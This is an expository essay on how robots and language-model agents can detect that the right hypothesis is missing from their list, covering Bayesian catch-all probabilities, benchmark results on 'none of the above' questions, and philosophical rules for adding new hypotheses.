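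When a person corrects the robot during a task, the robot needs an answer almost immediately, so Bobu and colleagues replaced the full calculation with a shortcut. The robot works out which listed features the person's push on the arm changed, and the smallest push that would have had the same effect on them. If the actual push was much larger, that suggests the person was trying to achieve something else. For example, a mostly sideways push is an inefficient way to bring the cup closer to the table.

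The researchers calibrated this measure on people whose aims they knew. Another twelve participants each corrected a particular feature, and the researchers calculated the β the robot would have inferred with and without that feature on its list. β was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature. From these data, the researchers estimated how often each value of β occurs for explained and unexplained corrections. The robot starts with a 50% probability that a correction is unexplained, updates it with Bayes' rule, and multiplies its usual adjustment by the probability that the correction is explained.

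That 50% is the closest thing here to a starting probability for the catch-all. This is the only one of these systems that uses data to answer Barnard's objection, because it bases the catch-all's predictions on recorded examples. The answer is limited, though, because the unexplained corrections in the sample concerned features such as the angle of the cup, and other missing features might produce different values.

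In the main user study, twelve people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high above the table or held it at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot's list included the relevant feature. Each person used both the new method and an older one that learned from every correction with a fixed β. The researchers measured regret, here the gap between the movement people were asked to teach and the one the robot made.

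When the robot lacked the feature, regret was significantly lower with the new method (p = 0.001), meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The robot's weights also changed less (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, the two methods had almost the same regret (p = 0.9991), so the new method did no visible harm. In a questionnaire, people reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the robot completed the task as they wanted (p = 0.35) or understood what they wanted (p = 0.46).

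The questionnaire results fit the method, which keeps the robot from learning a wrong lesson but doesn't teach it the right one. If someone pushes the arm away from a fragile vase, a robot with no notion of fragility discounts the push and carries on. The rise in the catch-all's probability was a good reason to distrust the push as evidence about the listed goals, but in a case like this the robot should also stop and ask.

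### Asking for the missing feature

A robot that asks a person for help needs a question the person can answer. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) propose that the robot ask only about the missing feature, instead of asking for complete demonstrations of the task and learning the goal from scratch. The person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is absent, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, then learns a quantity that falls steadily along each of these paths, and the robot adds it to its list of features. In experiments with a physical arm and a user study in simulation, the method needed less data than learning from full demonstrations, and what the robot learned worked better in new situations.

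*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that the robot asks the person for these paths once it detects that its set of features is incomplete. Asking is more useful than discounting because it gives the robot information that it could not have got from its own list.

The robot must still detect that something is missing, and correlated features can hide that. For example, a push on the arm may change both the distance to the person and the distance to the laptop. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) extends the method by letting the person move objects while the robot's movement stays the same. Because only the object changes, the robot has one explanation to consider for what the person wants.

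Other researchers have tried to make the robot's question more specific. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares three ways for a robot to request demonstrations. It can ask without explanation, first show what it would currently do, or first name the feature it is uncertain about, such as the laptop. The third request fills the feature's name into a fixed sentence, so it works only for features the robot can already name. When a feature is missing, the robot can report that it doesn't understand the person's correction, and the person has to work out what to teach it.

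## Whether language models notice that the right answer is missing

KnowNo's extra option protects a robot only if the language model gives that option weight when the right action is missing. A language model keeps no table of hypotheses and priors, so an engineer can't look up how much probability an agent built on one initially reserves for unlisted hypotheses. The agent's catch-all is whatever weight the model gives to an answer such as "none of the above" or "other". To use that weight as a warning, the agent must be able to reject a list that lacks the right answer, estimate how likely a list is to be incomplete, and ask a person when that probability is high. Most published tests concern the first ability, rejecting a list.

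### Rejecting a list

The usual test replaces the right answer to a multiple-choice question with "none of the other answers", which then becomes the right answer. In *None of the Others* (2025), Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco did this to 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public test of general knowledge, and to 950 unpublished questions from Spanish university entrance exams. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues did the same with medical exam questions. They sampled 100 and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct.

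| Questions | Model | Correct with the right answer listed | Correct after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU, English) | DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| | o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| | GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |
| Medicine | DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| | o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 43% |

The other three models in the medical study lost 18, 23 and 25 of the 68 questions, although the article's text and table differ on which model lost how many. The DeepSeek-R1 models and o3-mini held up best in both studies. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Accuracy on the original questions was a poor guide to accuracy on the changed ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on the original MMLU questions but 18 points lower on the changed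 ones.

Both groups of researchers take the losses as a sign that models rely on memorized patterns. Sánchez Salido and colleagues also point out that "none of the others" often appears in exams but is seldom the right answer, so a model may have learned to avoid it. That would explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, when random guessing would score about 25%.

In the terms used for the inspector, such a model has learned from exam papers to give "none of the others" a very low starting share. Suppose that share is 5% and the three other options get 31.7% each. The facts in the question rule out two of these and fit the third only one fifth as well as they fit "none of the others". The share for "none of the others" then rises to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.317 × 0.2), or 44%, so the model picks the wrong option. Starting from equal shares of 25%, it would have reached 83%. So a model could fail some of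 these questions while reasoning correctly from a prior that suits ordinary exams, though an agent that works outside exams needs a different one.

*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) describes models that calculated correctly, did not find their result among the options, and then recalculated repeatedly to match a listed number instead of choosing "Something else". Gemma misused that option in about 29% of its multiple-choice outputs, and Llama in about 14%.

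A model may also choose wrongly on a changed question because it never knew the answer. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, ruled this out by looking at questions that a model had answered correctly in all of several runs. They used 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each, deleted the right option, and let the model either pick one of the remaining nine or reply "ABSTAIN". A wrong pick lost one point and abstaining lost none. In the main test, the instructions told the model to abstain if no listed option was valid. The last two columns of the table show how often a model still picked a wrong option on questions it had reliably solved.

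| Model | Correct on the original questions | Wrong pick, told to abstain if no option is valid | Wrong pick, told only about the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 10.2% | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 12.8% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.1% | 31.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 19.4% | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 27.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 45.5% | 75.7% |

The newer models did better than the 2025 results might suggest, but even GPT-5 picked a wrong option on one in ten problems that it could solve. The warning made a large difference, but an agent in ordinary use gets none because nobody knows that the list is incomplete, so the last column is probably closer to its situation. On a smaller set of 340 questions from several subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option on 42% of the questions it had reliably solved, even with the warning. Kim and Jung caution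 against comparing the two sets directly, since the smaller one had fewer options per question and covered different material.

The size of the penalty hardly mattered, even though a larger one should make an agent more cautious. A right answer was worth 4 points, so an agent that gives an option probability p should pick it only if 4 × p exceeds the penalty × (1 − p). The option therefore needs a probability above 11% when the penalty is half a point, and above 33% when it is two points. GPT-5-mini's rate of wrong picks was 13.1% with the smaller penalty and 13.2% with the larger one. Either it was not comparing a probability with a threshold, or its probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that moving the threshold made almost no difference.

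*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 70 written cases, mostly of rare diseases, each with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses. In 18 of the cases, the true diagnosis was not among the candidates. With "None of the above" added to every list, GPT-6 Sol, the strongest model tested, never chose it, with or without extra reasoning. It chose correctly in 43 of the 52 cases that did list the true diagnosis, so it was not simply a weak diagnostician. GPT-6 Luna, a related model that returns a probability for each option and writes no text, chose "None of the above" in 4 of the 18 cases where the true diagnosis was missing.

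A small model called Laya rejected the list in 9 of the 18 cases where the right diagnosis was missing, the highest count, but it also did so in 32 of the 52 cases where the right diagnosis was available. Because it rejected most lists, it would have caught many bad ones even without noticing that the right answer was missing.

The test was difficult for two reasons. The candidates came from earlier AI systems, so the 18 cases were ones those systems had failed to diagnose. The instruction also asked for "the most likely diagnosis", which encourages a choice among diseases. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that reasoning alone solves the problem. Reasoning models do better when they can check each option and refute it, as in mathematics, but doctors can seldom refute a candidate diagnosis so cleanly.

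### Saying how likely it is that the list is incomplete

A model can reject a list of answers without giving a useful probability that the right one is missing, and an alarm needs that probability. Engineers can estimate it in several ways, one of which is to read the probability the model assigns to each offered option. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) compared these probabilities before and after the right answer was removed, using six models that answer questions about videos. The models were almost as confident in a wrong option as they had been in the right one. The probability of "None of the above" rose little and was near zero in most cases.

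Without an explicit catch-all, the probabilities of the listed choices must add up to 1. Jev and Liquid d1 are decision models, which return only a probability for each choice. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave them lists with no correct choice, such as a set of tools when none suited the request. The highest probability they gave any choice averaged between 49% and 87%, depending on the model and task. Like the inspector's 99.99997% for the careless kitchen, these figures can be reasonable only if we assume that one of the choices is right.

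A language model gives some probability to every possible next word, so the probabilities of the listed answers usually add up to less than 1. Suppose a model completes the sentence "The kitchen is" with "careless" 60% of the time and "clean" 10% of the time. Much of the other 30% could belong to "filthy" or "not very clean", which restate a listed hypothesis, so the remainder may overstate the probability that the right answer is missing. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls this remainder "unexpressed mass" and treats it as a sign that the listed answers don't cover every possible meaning or wording. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) keeps the unmatched probability as a separate category but warns that it does not represent a further state of the world.

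An engineer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that the confidence models state mostly falls between 80% and 100%, and that reasoning models rarely give values in the middle of the scale. An agent whose stated probabilities jump between the extremes is unsuited to an alarm set at 5% or 20%. The paper also reports that asking for several candidates, each with its own probability, improved calibration for some models and question sets, but this gain concerned the listed candidates, not the possibilities left off the list.

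*LAVA* (2025), a system that uses GPT-5 to work out causes of death from interviews with relatives, calculates the remainder instead of asking the model for it. GPT-5 names up to five causes, and the system gives each place in the ranking a weight tuned on data. It divides the remaining probability among all other causes in proportion to how common they were in the training data. The catch-all's share therefore comes from records, as the inspector's 1.6% did, and covers only causes that already appear in those records.

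A model's probability for "other" would be calibrated if, for example, a fifth of the lists where it gave "other" 20% lacked the right answer. Nobody appears to have published this check for a current model. The evidence on listed options is not encouraging. In the rheumatology study, answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 90% were right 98.5% of the time on exam questions but only 84.6% of the time on case descriptions, even when the true diagnosis was among the options.

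### Parts that add up to more than the whole

Nobody seems to have repeated the fault-tree experiment about cars on language models, but some recent tests come close. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested predictions of support theory on Jev and on Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, using questions where exactly one of three labels applied. Both gave "A or B" less probability than the sum of the probabilities they gave A and B separately. The average shortfall was 13.7 percentage points for Jev and 4.1 for Qwen. If Jev gave 20% each to contaminated strips and a bad batch of meat, a shortfall of that size would leave about 26% for "strips or meat" instead of 40%.

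*Beyond Calibration* also found that Jev's probabilities came closer to adding up with two hypotheses than with three, as people's do. "Something else" stands for a long list of possibilities without naming any, so it may well lose even more probability than "A or B", though this has yet to be shown.

*When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) finds a similar fault in small models that make decisions about images. The researchers merged some of the options and checked whether the probabilities still agreed. On questions where the smallest model's top probability was below 50%, its inconsistency score rose from 16.0 to 28.9 after ordinary training on correct answers. CORE, a method that aims at consistency, brought the score down to 7.8. Training a model to choose correctly can therefore make its probabilities for grouped options less consistent.

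To be usable, a catch-all's probability must also be consistent with the other probabilities in a calculation. The inspector's 10.9% chance of a first positive dish followed from her starting share and the predictions of "something else" and her two kitchens. A model that stated the same inputs and then gave the next dish a 20% chance of testing positive would contradict itself. *Latent Coherence* (2026) checked seven recent models for such contradictions. The models made almost no errors when diagnostic questions supplied all the numbers. Their errors grew when the questions described the situation only in words. In the worst group of these word-only questions, the typical mismatch was a factor of about 1.2 in the odds for the GPT model and about 2.2 for Claude Haiku. Questions about an unlisted cause are always word-only, because nobody can supply the numbers.

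*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that earlier models broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled human errors, and that larger models tended to give more consistent answers. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) showed that a model could answer that all outcomes were equally likely while its next-word probabilities strongly favoured one. Models have since become much better at arithmetic from stated numbers, but some decision models still favour one of several equivalent options. When Munot gave GPT-6 Luna five identical copies of a correct choice, its highest and lowest probabilities for them differed by between 51 and 79 points on average, and it usually picked the first copy. Shuffling the list may therefore also change the probability it gives to "none of the above".

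### Asking a person

An agent that notices a gap still has to act on it. Kim and Jung's "ABSTAIN" is close to a request for help, but it ends the question without anyone supplying the missing answer. They also cite RiskEval, a 2026 test in which models often answered despite their uncertainty, even when the penalty made abstaining the better choice. So a model with good probabilities might still fail to act on them.

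An engineer can take that decision away from the model by referring every answer below a fixed probability to a person. Madrid-García and colleagues simulated this with a threshold of 90%. In the 52 cases that listed the true diagnosis, GPT-6 Sol passed the threshold 23 times and was right every time, so a doctor would have had to review the other 29. In the 18 cases without the true diagnosis, the rule should have referred everything, but six of the nine model set-ups gave at least one wrong diagnosis a probability of 90% or more, so those cases would not have reached a doctor. The rule works only if the leading candidate's probability falls when the true answer is missing, and the video study suggests that it often does not.

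Even when a model does ask for more evidence, it may not ask for the facts it would recognize as decisive. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, had GPT-5.5 request evidence one item at a time in 181 medical cases. Of its requests, 58.7% produced a new fact, a quarter repeated something already known, and the rest matched nothing in the case record. After three requests, the model's diagnosis was right in 33% of cases. When it first saw the whole record and picked out the three most useful facts, those facts alone led to the right diagnosis in 74%. Offering a menu of possible requests did not help.

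In these experiments, the test either instructs the model to ask or uses a fixed threshold to decide whether it asks. KnowNo comes closer to testing whether a model notices a missing answer, but it does not report separate results for cases where the right action was missing. A study of current models would have to remove the right answer without warning, let the model choose whether to act or ask, and count how often it asks with complete and incomplete lists of answers.

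## Adding a new hypothesis after help arrives

Suppose the inspector asks for help, and a laboratory technician tells her that the strips may be contaminated. She can now add to her list the hypothesis that every dish tests positive whatever the kitchen does. She still has to decide how probable it is and how to change the probabilities that the kitchen is clean or careless. She can't use Bayes' rule to decide either, because it only moves probability between hypotheses that already have some.

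It seems natural for her to count the five positives as evidence for contamination without testing more dishes, and Wenmackers and Romeijn want a rule that lets her do this. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 why this is awkward for a Bayesian. Evidence that an agent has already taken into account can't change the agent's probabilities again, yet scientists have sometimes treated old observations as support for a new theory. The philosopher Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that scientists in such cases learn that the new theory explains the old observations. Wenmackers and Romeijn sympathize with this approach but object that it assumes the new theory already has a probability. They begin with how the theory gets that probability.

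### Taking probability out of the catch-all

In 1992 the philosopher of science John Earman described a method in which new theories are "shaven off" from the catch-all. The catch-all "serves as a well for initial probabilities for as yet unborn theories". The older theories keep their probabilities because a new theory's probability comes entirely out of the catch-all.

Wenmackers and Romeijn turn this into a rule. The agent goes back to the state before any data and chooses a prior for the new hypothesis, which it takes out of the catch-all's starting share. Whatever remains is the starting share of a smaller catch-all. The agent then works out how probable the new hypothesis would have made the data, and applies Bayes' rule to the longer list. Let q be the newcomer's prior when we set the catch-all aside and consider only the listed hypotheses. Then

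prior of an old hypothesis on the longer list = (1 − q) × its prior on the shorter list

The probabilities of the old hypotheses all shrink by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same, as they did when the inspector first reserved some probability for a catch-all.

If the inspector gives all three hypotheses equal priors, only the likelihoods matter. Five positives are certain if the strips are contaminated and have a probability of 0.00032 if the kitchen is careless, so contamination is 1 ÷ 0.00032, or 3,125, times as probable as a careless kitchen. Contamination now has a probability of 99.97%, and the probability of a careless kitchen has fallen from 99.99997% to 0.03%. The five results are now evidence against a careless kitchen, although nobody has tested another dish.

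Equal priors are not available to an inspector whose catch-all started at 1%, because a newcomer can take no more than the reserve holds. Suppose she gives contamination half of what she has, or 0.5%. The careless kitchen has a prior of 49.5%, so after five positives the ratio of contamination to careless is

(0.005 × 1) ÷ (0.495 × 0.00032) = 32

Contamination still has 97% of the probability on the longer list. But "half" was arbitrary, and Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest setting such priors from base rates or other objective information. If 6 of the office's 2,000 past inspections had involved contaminated strips, the prior would be 0.3% and the ratio 19.

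Using a base rate also keeps her from counting the five positives twice, as she would if she gave contamination a high prior because it explains them so well. The 0.3% doesn't depend on those results, because the office collected its file before she visited the restaurant.

Aronowitz argues in *The Problem of New Theories* that the right response to a new theory should depend partly on its origin. People reach some new theories by careful reasoning, hear of others from somebody else, and hit on others by chance. A technician's suggestion should get a higher prior if it is the most common fault in the laboratory's records than if it is a guess.

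Shaving off also conflicts with the prediction the inspector had given her catch-all. Wenmackers and Romeijn require the new hypothesis and the smaller catch-all together to give the data exactly as much probability as the old catch-all did. Her catch-all averaged over all infection rates, which gave five positives a probability of 1/6. If contamination had been half of the catch-all, that half alone would have contributed 1/2. A run of a hundred positives had a probability of 1/101, so contamination could have made up at most 1/101 of the catch-all, and this limit drops towards zero as the run grows.

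Her old prediction therefore did not allow for strips that always test positive. She has to replace it, which is a reason to treat the catch-all's prediction as a provisional summary of unknown causes and not as a claim about the kitchen. If the catch-all keeps the remaining 0.5% and its prediction is again an average over all rates, then after five positives contamination has a probability of 83%, the catch-all 14%, and the careless kitchen under 3%. The catch-all is down from 91% but still above the 5% threshold at which she would ask for help.

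### A reserve that runs low

Earman was not satisfied with shaving off. Each new theory takes some probability from the catch-all, so later theories start with less, until one has "not much of a fighting chance". This worry applies to any catch-all with a definite probability, and an agent with an alarm needs such a catch-all.

The table follows an inspector who starts with a reserve of 1% and gives each new hypothesis half of the remaining reserve. The last column assumes that the new hypothesis, like contamination, makes five positives certain.

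| Order of arrival | Newcomer's prior | Left in the catch-all | Newcomer against the careless kitchen after five positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5% | 0.5% | 32 to 1 |
| Second | 0.25% | 0.25% | 16 to 1 |
| Fifth | 0.03% | 0.03% | 2 to 1 |
| Tenth | 0.001% | 0.001% | 1 to 16 |

After ten halvings, about one part in 100,000 is left. The same hypothesis wins easily if it is somebody's first idea and loses if it is their tenth, though the order has nothing to do with how plausible it is.

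More data can correct this, though. Each further positive dish multiplies the odds of contamination against the careless kitchen by five, so even the tenth idea would overtake after two more. An inspector can test two more dishes, but Earman was writing about scientific theories, and a scientist who studies a rare event may never get comparable evidence.

Another remedy is to refill the catch-all to 1% after every addition by lowering the probability of each listed hypothesis in proportion, which keeps their ratios the same. The Good-Turing count supports this, because a cause that turns up for the first time adds one to the number of causes seen once and so slightly raises the estimated chance of finding another new one.

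### When the terms of the problem change

Earman also thought that shaving off misdescribes scientific revolutions. Wenmackers and Romeijn quote his distinction between two forms of theory change. In the milder form, someone proposes a possibility that belonged among the serious candidates but had gone unnoticed. In the more radical form, the space of possibilities changes.

Contamination is mostly of the milder kind, since it is one more claim about how often strips test positive. But it also changes how the inspector describes what she saw, from "five infected dishes" to five dishes that appear to be infected. Wenmackers and Romeijn conclude that an agent should never alter its raw data. An agent that had stored only the word "infected" would have to reinterpret its records before it could consider the technician's suggestion.

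The laboratory would make a larger change if it replaced the strips with a test that identifies the strain of Salmonella. The hypothesis "20% of dishes test positive" doesn't specify how often each strain occurs, so she couldn't use the old likelihoods to predict the new test's results. Wenmackers and Romeijn admit that their rule covers only new hypotheses about a fixed set of possible observations, and that changes to that set are generally more radical.

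Accepting this and restricting Bayesian reasoning to the quiet periods between revolutions could leave it applying to almost nothing. Earman argues, in a passage Aronowitz quotes, that if every transfer of probability from the catch-all to a new hypothesis counts as a revolution, then revolutions happen with "monotonous frequency".

### Maher's defence of the standard theory

One could deny that Bayesians need an extra rule by saying that an ideal Bayesian would have considered every theory in advance. According to Aronowitz, Glymour anticipated this reply and thought it defeated the purpose of explaining how scientific argument works, even at its best.

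Maher (1995), in *Probabilities for new theories*, defends Bayesian theory without that assumption. He concludes that, contrary to a widespread view, it can handle theories nobody had thought of before. Agents can use it to work out what sorts of method they should use to assign probabilities to new theories, and it allows the probabilities of existing theories to change as a result.

How far he disagrees with Wenmackers and Romeijn depends on what the standard theory includes. They have in mind an agent that starts with a fixed list and changes its probabilities only by conditioning on data. An agent that may also reason about which probabilities to adopt can go beyond its list. The axioms of probability allow the inspector to adopt a new set of priors when the technician calls. She would still need to know which set to adopt, and the best-known proposal is to preserve the ratios.

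### Reverse Bayesianism

In 2013, the economists Karni and Vierø proposed ratio preservation as a general principle for agents whose awareness grows, calling it reverse Bayesianism. When an agent learns that a hypothesis is false, Bayes' rule removes it and scales up the others, preserving their ratios. When an agent thinks of a new hypothesis, reverse Bayesianism adds it and scales down the others, again preserving their ratios. The two steps cancel, so if the inspector adds contamination and a laboratory then rules it out, she returns to the probabilities she had before the technician called.

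Aronowitz illustrates the principle with pears she finds in her fridge. She thinks it about 80% likely that her roommate went shopping and 20% likely that nobody did. Then it occurs to her that her friend Nina, who grows pears, may have visited. If she gives Nina's visit a probability of, say, 25%, then under reverse Bayesianism the roommate hypothesis falls to 60% and the "nobody" hypothesis to 15%, so their ratio is still four to one.

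Steele and Stefánsson object that a new thought can reasonably change the old ratios as well. In Aronowitz's version of their objection, the pears have leaves and no stickers, which suggests that they came from a farm, but her roommate always shops at a big supermarket. Once she distinguishes farm pears from shop pears, "my roommate went shopping" becomes less likely relative to "nobody did", so the old ratio of four to one is no longer right.

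Defenders of reverse Bayesianism can answer that this change comes from evidence. She had seen the leaves but had not used them, because they could not help her choose between her old hypotheses. Suppose that a supermarket pear has leaves 5% of the time, and that pears already in the house have them 20% of the time. Bayes' rule then turns four-to-one odds in favor of the supermarket into even odds, and the priors can still follow ratio preservation. This answer works whenever somebody can identify the overlooked evidence. It fails if thinking of the new hypothesis changes what an old one means, and Aronowitz remarks that "nobody went shopping" does seem to mean something new once Nina is considered.

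The inspector's hypotheses change their meaning in this way. Before the technician called, "the strip is positive" and "the dish is infected" meant the same thing to her, and she gave both a probability of 10.5% for a first dish. Suppose she adds contamination with a prior of one third and assumes it is unrelated to the kitchen. The chance of a positive strip rises to 40%, while the chance of an infected dish stays at 10.5%. She can't preserve both the ratio of positive to negative and the ratio of infected to uninfected unless she gives contamination zero probability. The philosopher Anna Mahtani has raised an objection of this form to reverse Bayesianism.

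The ambiguity matters most for the question she came to settle, whether the kitchen is careless or clean. If the strips are bad, the five positives are no evidence about the kitchen, which is as likely to be clean as careless. With contamination at 97%, the kitchen has about a 51% probability of being careless and a 49% probability of being clean. But ratio preservation seemed to imply that careless would remain 3.2 million times as probable as clean.

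Both figures are correct, because they concern different claims. The old hypotheses were "clean, with sound strips" and "careless, with sound strips", and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. Wenmackers and Romeijn define a hypothesis by the probabilities it gives to the observations, which removes the ambiguity for their rule. An agent has to apply the rule to these complete hypotheses before adding up the probabilities of the cases in which the kitchen is careless. If it applied the rule to "careless" alone, it would still close the restaurant.

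Steele and Stefánsson go further and allow the ratio between any two probabilities to change whenever awareness grows. Aronowitz objects that this makes their account so flexible that it is hard to find a case that would count against it. The flexibility is also risky for a machine that takes suggestions from people, because a single remark could overturn the results of a thousand observations. It seems better by default to keep the ratios between complete hypotheses fixed unless the helper supplies evidence that bears on them.

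### Hypotheses tailored to the past

Earman feared that new hypotheses would get too little probability. Sterkenburg and de Heide think the danger is rather that they get too much.

Sterkenburg and de Heide ask whether an agent that keeps accepting new hypotheses will eventually predict well once the true one is on its list. If new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, it will, because from then on the agent is an ordinary Bayesian with a fixed list that contains the true hypothesis. If they keep arriving forever, Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that no version of Wenmackers and Romeijn's method guarantees this, whether or not the agent includes the catch-all in its calculations.

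In their main example, a coin is fair, and an agent assigns 99% probability to that hypothesis and keeps 1% in reserve. After 20 tosses, somebody proposes that fate had fixed this sequence of results and that the next toss has a 90% chance of landing heads. The agent gives this theory half of its reserve. The observed sequence was certain under the new theory but had a probability of about one in a million if the coin is fair, so the new theory's posterior probability is 99.98%. The agent now expects heads with a probability of 90%.

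Later tosses show that the theory is false, but by then somebody has tailored another one to the longer record. Earman's shrinking reserve doesn't stop such theories from winning. If successive newcomers get a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the 1%, each has half the prior of the one before. But each extra toss also halves the likelihood of the fair-coin hypothesis. False theories can therefore keep winning if the wait before each new one is about one toss longer than the last. The tenth, for example, needs 18 tosses since the ninth. The agent's predictions will then be badly wrong infinitely often, even though the truth was on its list from the start.

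Sterkenburg and de Heide concede that nobody would keep adding hypotheses so mindlessly in a real inquiry, and that people normally look for new ones only when the old ones fit badly. An alarm provides some of this restraint. Once the truth is on the list with a reasonable probability, the limit on false alarms makes further requests for help unlikely, and the helper adds hypotheses only when asked. This protection disappears if people can volunteer hypotheses or if the agent invents its own.

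### No credit for old data

The false theories in the coin example win because they get credit for predictions they never made. Sterkenburg and de Heide remove this credit with a device from research on combining the advice of many forecasters: they treat a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did. Its likelihood for the old data is then the product of the probabilities that the agent gave to each result at the time. The old data therefore favour neither the new hypothesis nor the agent's existing ones, so the new hypothesis starts with a posterior equal to its prior.

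With this change, a limited reserve is enough. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that once the true hypothesis is on the list, the agent's probabilities for the next observation converge on the true ones with probability 1, however many false hypotheses arrive later. The main step is showing that new hypotheses can never receive more probability than the reserve holds. An agent with 1% left in its catch-all will give any future run of results at least 99% of the probability it would have given without further new hypotheses. For the coin, the tailored theory would have entered at about 0.5%, and the predicted chance of heads would have moved from 50% to 50.2%.

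The drawback of this protection is that the inspector's five positives no longer count in favour of contamination, so it enters with a probability of 0.5% and the careless-kitchen hypothesis keeps nearly all the rest. The table shows what happens if she keeps testing dishes and they all turn out positive. The percentages exclude the probability left in the catch-all.

| Further positive dishes | Contamination, with credit for the first five | Contamination, without credit |
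|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.9% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 99.4% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 11% |
| 3 | 99.97% | 39% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 76% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 94% |
| 6 | over 99.99% | 98.7% |

She needs to test four more dishes before contamination becomes the most probable explanation, and six before it is as probable as shaving off made it immediately. Wenmackers and Romeijn set out to allow the opposite, since their inspector tests no further dishes. She can test fewer dishes if she dips a fresh strip in sterile water, which gives as much evidence as many dishes. Scientists who cannot repeat their observations have no such shortcut, and for them a rule that ignores old evidence discards most of what they know.

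Contaminated strips are also a poor example of a tailored theory, because the hypothesis is simple and may have been in the office's file long before this inspection. It seems reasonable to give a hypothesis full credit for old data if it was already on a list before the results came in, and none if somebody composed it after seeing them. The file contains only 40 causes, so hypotheses with full credit would run out, and the guarantee should hold from then on.

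Refilling the catch-all is harder to reconcile with the theorem. If the inspector restores the 1% after every addition, and each new hypothesis takes 0.5%, the guaranteed 99% becomes 0.995ⁿ after n additions. That is about 50% after 138 additions, and it approaches zero as more arrive. She would have a reserve that never runs out, but she would give up certain convergence in the long run. The practical loss may be small, because a false hypothesis that enters at 0.5% can shift her next prediction by only half a percentage point.

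The theorem covers only predictions of the next observation. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that it extends to predictions of the whole future, but they have not proved this. The theorem also guarantees only accurate predictions, not the right explanation, so an agent that only tests dishes might never learn whether the strips or the kitchen were at fault.

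## Testing the alarm and finding the errors it misses

Nobody will suggest contaminated strips to the inspector unless her alarm sounds, so she needs to know beforehand how reliable it is. She can test it by leaving a hypothesis she knows is true out of the calculation and checking whether the catch-all's share of the probability rises.

### Deleting the truth

The test has four steps.

1. Collect cases whose true explanation somebody has established, such as the 200 incidents in the office's file, or simulate cases from a listed hypothesis.
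2. Delete the true explanation from the list and run the agent on the data in their original order.
3. Record whether the alarm sounds, how many observations it needs, and what harm the agent does before then.
4. Put the explanation back and run the same cases again. Every alarm is now a false one.

The inspector can try this by deleting the careless kitchen from her hypotheses. The clean kitchen then has 99% of the probability, and the catch-all, which averages over all infection rates, has 1%. She simulates many visits to a kitchen that infects 20% of its dishes, tests ten dishes on each visit, and passes the kitchen as clean if the alarm does not go off.

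| Alarm threshold | Alarm within ten dishes, "careless" deleted | Careless kitchens passed as clean | Dish by which half the visits would raise the alarm | False alarms within ten dishes, "careless" restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 30% | 5th | 9.6% |
| 50% | 42% | 58% | 12th | 0.35% |

False alarms are about twice as common here as in the averages given earlier because all these kitchens are careless, while those averages included clean kitchens, which almost never set off the alarm. At the 5% threshold, one positive among the first three dishes triggers the alarm, and otherwise she needs a second positive. In 11% of the visits all ten dishes test negative, so no alarm could have caught the problem. She misses another 19% of visits because the only positive comes after the third dish.

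The office should report the results separately for each deleted cause. Contaminated strips that turn every dish positive always set off the 5% alarm at the second dish, so a test made up mostly of such cases would make the alarm look nearly perfect.

### Hypotheses that somebody had already thought of

A deletion test can only use explanations that somebody has named, which makes the alarm look better than it is. A cause usually gets into the office's file because it produced a strange result that somebody investigated. Causes that produce ordinary-looking results don't get into the file, so the test can't include them. The designer may also know the deleted explanations and choose a catch-all that fits them.

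Secrecy can solve the second problem. SAIL-ON, a program of the American military research agency DARPA, tested whether AI systems could cope with sudden, lasting and unannounced changes. *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (Holder, Eaves and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that used records from four homes with motion, door, light and temperature sensors. The system had to identify what the resident was doing, such as cooking or sleeping. At a random point between days 30 and 50 of a 200-day record, the testers introduced one of eight kinds of change, such as visitors in the home or a room whose sensors stopped working. The developers learned what the changes were only after the evaluation.

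Holder and colleagues' detector, OTACON, builds a probability model of normal sensor data and looks for a lasting shift in how improbable new data are under that model. They report that it handled all eight kinds of change better than a leading existing method. But the testers had to think of the changes themselves, and they left out new activities by the resident because they had no real data on such activities.

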